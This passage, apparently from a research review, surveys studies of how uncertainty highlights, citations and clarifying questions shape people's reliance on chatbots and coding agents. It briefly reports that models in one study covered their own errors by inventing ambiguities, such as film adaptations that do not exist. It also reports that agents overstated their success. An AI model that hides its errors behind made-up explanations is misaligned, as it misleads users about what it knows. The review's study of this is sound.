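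The researchers then gave 18 people aged 18 to 26 two long answers about people, historical events or scientific topics. Participants had to prepare each answer for a teammate and could check only five items in it. They used U-Lens for one answer and saw a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence of the other. On average, they wasted 0.13 of their five checks on correct items with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished sooner with U-Lens (22 minutes instead of 29). Their judgments of whether the checked items were correct were more accurate with U-Lens (72.5% compared with 62.5%), but this difference was not significant.

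Both displays used the same estimates for sentences, so U-Lens probably did better because it pointed to smaller targets, ranked them and explained the problem. The experiment can't separate the effects of these features. It also had no group that read unmarked text, so it doesn't show whether either display is better than no display.

Some participants worried about what they had skipped. One said of a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Several programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed that code without highlights was correct. *SpanUQ* warns about this assumption, especially when the marks depend on whether repeated answers agree, because a mistake that the model makes every time goes unmarked.

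Whether marks help therefore depends on what readers would have done without them. In the example of 100 claims, someone who would have checked 20 at random finds five more errors by checking the 20 marked claims instead. Someone who would have checked all 100 saves 80 checks by checking only the marked claims, but misses the three unmarked errors.

### When an agent delivers a whole program

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests by itself, sometimes for hours. It then typically submits a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer reviews before they become part of the software. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study in which researchers worked with prospective users on review tools, describes reading every line of a large change as slow, tiring and error-prone, and argues that tools should guide reviewers to the parts that need the most care.

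The same study associates high trust with simple code whose tokens are probably correct, and low trust with complex code where the agent has low internal confidence. The experiment with 30 programmers gives reason to doubt that token probabilities can distinguish these two cases well.

Long programs add another problem, because each token's probability depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose an agent has to decide whether the prices in a database include tax, and nothing in the files settles the question. It gives "yes" a probability of 55% and writes the next 300 lines on that assumption. Nearly every token in those lines has a probability above 95%, so if the assumption is wrong, the reviewer sees 300 wrong lines with almost none of them marked as uncertain. The only sign of doubt may be in the agent's working notes, which the reviewer might never open.

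Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, argue that information about uncertainty can change meaning or disappear whenever one part of a system passes its work to another. Human reviewers can't recover information lost between two software components. In one of their examples, an assistant is asked whether a contractor may buy a laptop, but finds mostly rules about employees. A manager could act on the note "no rule found for contractors", whereas a general warning of low confidence would not identify that gap.

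An agent could also give one probability that the whole task succeeded, but these estimates have been much too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that three coding agents overestimated their success rates, which were actually 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the paper's opening example, the estimate is 72% before the agent writes any code and rises to 78% while it is working. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the error may have changed.

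Even an accurate final estimate would not show where the work went wrong. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) adds that an agent's own actions determine what it learns later. An agent that opens the wrong file at the start may never find evidence of the mistake, and so have no reason to become less confident.

A score for each step would be more specific, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows that well-calibrated scores for the steps do not guarantee a well-calibrated score for the whole run. The same is true of the separate claims in a chatbot's answer. In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number.

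In the tests, agents were also overconfident late in their runs, but averaging over all steps hid this. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it estimates a 70% chance of success early in a run, but only 60% of the time when it gives the same estimate near the end. With equal numbers of early and late estimates, the agent looks perfectly calibrated overall. A reviewer who sees the finished work would get the late, overconfident estimates.

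Some reviewers also see comments from a second AI system, which serve much the same purpose as marks. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from one such tool, CodeRabbit. Some rejected comments were wrong, and others were redundant or did not fit what the developer was trying to do. Developers who see so many unhelpful comments may start to ignore the useful ones too. The same paper cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, in which some ways of using agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

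No published experiment appears to have tested whether people review an agent's finished work better when they can see how uncertain it was about particular lines or steps. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research reveals little even about how reviewers decide whether AI-written changes are trustworthy enough to approve. Highlights that save a minute on a ten-minute exercise might save much more on a large pull request, or there might be too many to use. The closest evidence may be a 2025 experiment by He, Hemmer and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, that showed people the separate steps of a language model's decision process. Participants became more critical, but the extra information overloaded them, and their results with the AI did not improve.

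## Citations and clarifying questions as signs of doubt

A chatbot can cite the guideline or web page behind a claim, which lets readers check the claim in a way that a confidence score does not. It can also ask what the user meant before it answers, which shows that the request was ambiguous. A classifier rarely does either, because it always answers the same question and usually has no documents to cite.

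### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The preregistered experiment randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The links worked, unlike the source icons in Warren and colleagues' screenshots, but participants were not supposed to search the web themselves.

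| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. But even with sources, people did little better than chance. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, which also explains why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources.

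Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the chatbot was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for answers with neither sources nor an explanation). So people seem both to check links and to take them as a sign that the answer is good.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

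### How often people check

Sources can expose an error only if someone reads them. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened at least one link on 26% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. They still gave the wrong answer in most of these cases, although the researchers found the sources relevant and generally accurate.

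Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found even less checking when 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations picked at random from answers to other people's questions. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address on only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

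Logs of real conversations give a rough idea of what people do outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. This figure doesn't measure how often people verified answers, because it includes users who simply proposed an alternative and leaves out anyone who opened a link or searched the web without mentioning it.

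The same logs suggest that chatbots often give users no link to open. About 32% of their answers contained wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a small check found that about a third of the phrases the software identified did not appeal to an authority. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, appeals to authority appear to be much more common than links.

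Other signs of uncertainty can draw attention away from sources. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people opened fewer links when they saw a score for each reasoning step.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

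Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Its rows correspond to RAIR, the share of right advice accepted, and RSR, the share of wrong advice resisted.

| | Physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
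|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation can seem to support a wrong answer because the source covers the right subject. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and cites a real guideline on that drug. The guideline may confirm that the drug suits the patient's condition but contain nothing about the dose. A physician who recognizes the drug and the condition may conclude that the whole recommendation has support, and trust it as if it came with a high confidence score.

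The physicians' ratings did help predict whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. So it made sense to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported.

The physicians would have done better to follow CORA more often. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements in the table, but would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. They made 61 errors by rejecting right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice. Even when they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. But accepting wrong advice may be the more serious error, because the system causes the physician to give up a right answer, whereas a physician who rejects right advice is no worse off than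 without the system.

The study does not establish that the citations caused physicians to change their minds. Every answer came with citations, so there was no comparison with the same answers without them. The researchers also did not vary how well the citations supported the answers. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing to see support in a passage and also more willing to change their answers. The questions on which a wrong answer seemed well supported may also have been harder. The researchers told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but that may be difficult.

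The figures for resisting wrong advice are also imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. With a citation that seemed supportive, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. Part of the overall rise in accuracy may have come from giving physicians a second chance to think.

The researchers propose an experiment to test whether apparent support changes decisions. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and with no passages. Including questions for which the system finds little relevant material would also help, because this study used only questions for which CORA had judged its search results sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

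### Lawyers and recruiters

Lawyers face a cruder version of the same problem when a chatbot invents its sources. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious court decisions generated by an AI system. A lawyer can find out that a decision does not exist by looking it up, but finding out that a real decision does not support the argument takes more work, because the lawyer has to read it.

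A recruiter reading an AI-written summary of a candidate could check a claim quickly if it linked to the relevant line of the résumé. But links don't show what the summary leaves out, such as a relevant job, and a recruiter who finds that every link works may feel less need to read the résumé. None of the experiments on citations described above studied lawyers or recruiters at work, so it is unclear whether either group would respond as the physicians did.

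### Answering, asking or abstaining

A system that is unsure can answer anyway, ask the user a question, or abstain, which means declining to answer. Let $e$ be the chance that an immediate answer is wrong, $e'$ the chance that it is wrong after a clarifying question, and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer. If a question costs the user $c$ and abstaining costs $a$, the expected costs are

$$\text{answer: } eL, \qquad \text{ask: } c + e'L, \qquad \text{abstain: } a.$$

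Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes, a clarifying question takes one, and abstaining sends the user to a search engine for four. If the chance of error is 30% because the request is ambiguous, and a question would reduce it to 5%, the user loses 3 minutes on average if the system answers and 1.5 if it asks, so it should ask. If the 30% comes from missing knowledge, a question doesn't reduce it. The user then loses 4 minutes on average if the system asks, so it should answer. If missing knowledge makes the chance of error 60%, the user loses 6 minutes on average if the system answers, 7 if it asks and 4 if it abstains, so it should abstain. A confidence score would be 70% in both of the first two cases, although the system should ask in one and answer in the other.

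In practice, systems have to estimate these quantities or use a rougher rule. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, have a model answer the same question ten times, then show it the ten answers. They instruct it to reply if the answers mostly agree, ask which reading the user meant if they address different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. For example, the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour, so a mixture of these names is a reason to ask.

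Without such instructions, the six models they tested asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions. With the method, using the best instructions for each model, accuracy on the questions the models did not abstain from rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Much of this gain came from the models abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. Another model played the user, so the test doesn't show how people would react.

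The models were much worse at identifying when clarification was needed. Between 55% and 64% of the questions that prompted a clarifying question were ambiguous, compared with about 52% to 55% of those the models answered directly. The models sometimes attributed their own errors to made-up ambiguities, for example by citing film adaptations that don't exist. A clarifying question that seems to be about what the user meant can therefore be a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

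### People check less after a clarifying question

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested clarifying questions with 180 people who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one of them.

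| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged when it met all requirements | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also accepted more recommendations, but acceptance rose about as much for faulty recommendations as for good ones. Part of the increase was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant tailor its recommendations to users' preferences. The experiment did not separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting recommendations that fit better.

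People were especially likely to miss errors in the parts the questions had covered. In one scenario, someone needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves. It then recommends a lock they can install themselves, but delivery takes two weeks. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant had not asked about. They also pointed out the error less often (23% compared with 37%).

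Preferences may also explain some of this gap. The assistant picked an option at random for the part it had not asked about, so people had more reason to want that part changed. Still, the result suggests that a clarifying question can also reassure people about details it doesn't resolve. The answer "I'll install it myself" resolves one ambiguity but doesn't indicate whether the delivery date is right.

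### Describing how the system understood the request

A system can also act on its best guess and make that guess easy to check. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* studied a puzzle in which a person sees the target pattern and an AI model sees 24 similar pieces. The person gives instructions such as "the pink piece", which may fit several pieces. When the models saw images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, so it was at least partly asking where mistakes were more likely.

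The models' own uncertainty rose when the instructions became vaguer, but barely changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one. Errors rose sharply in both cases. With lookalikes on the board, a model often became confident in the wrong piece instead of dividing its confidence between them. A system that asks clarifying questions only when the model is unsure would miss many of these mistakes.

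The researchers then had 210 people judge recorded moves from the puzzle, in which the AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
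| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Among the versions where the board stayed hidden, the hedges in the third row helped most, but the researchers had placed them using the correct answers, which a real system would not have. When the hedges were placed using the model's own uncertainty, people were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone. Some of those hedges fell on right moves, which people then accepted 49% of the time, down from 87%.

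Participants did not see clarifying questions, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle, so the study can't show which approach would finish it with the fewest mistakes or the least effort. But the description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. The description also doesn't require the system to know when it is unsure. Similarly, a chatbot asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* could name the film version in its answer, so a user who meant the other version would notice.
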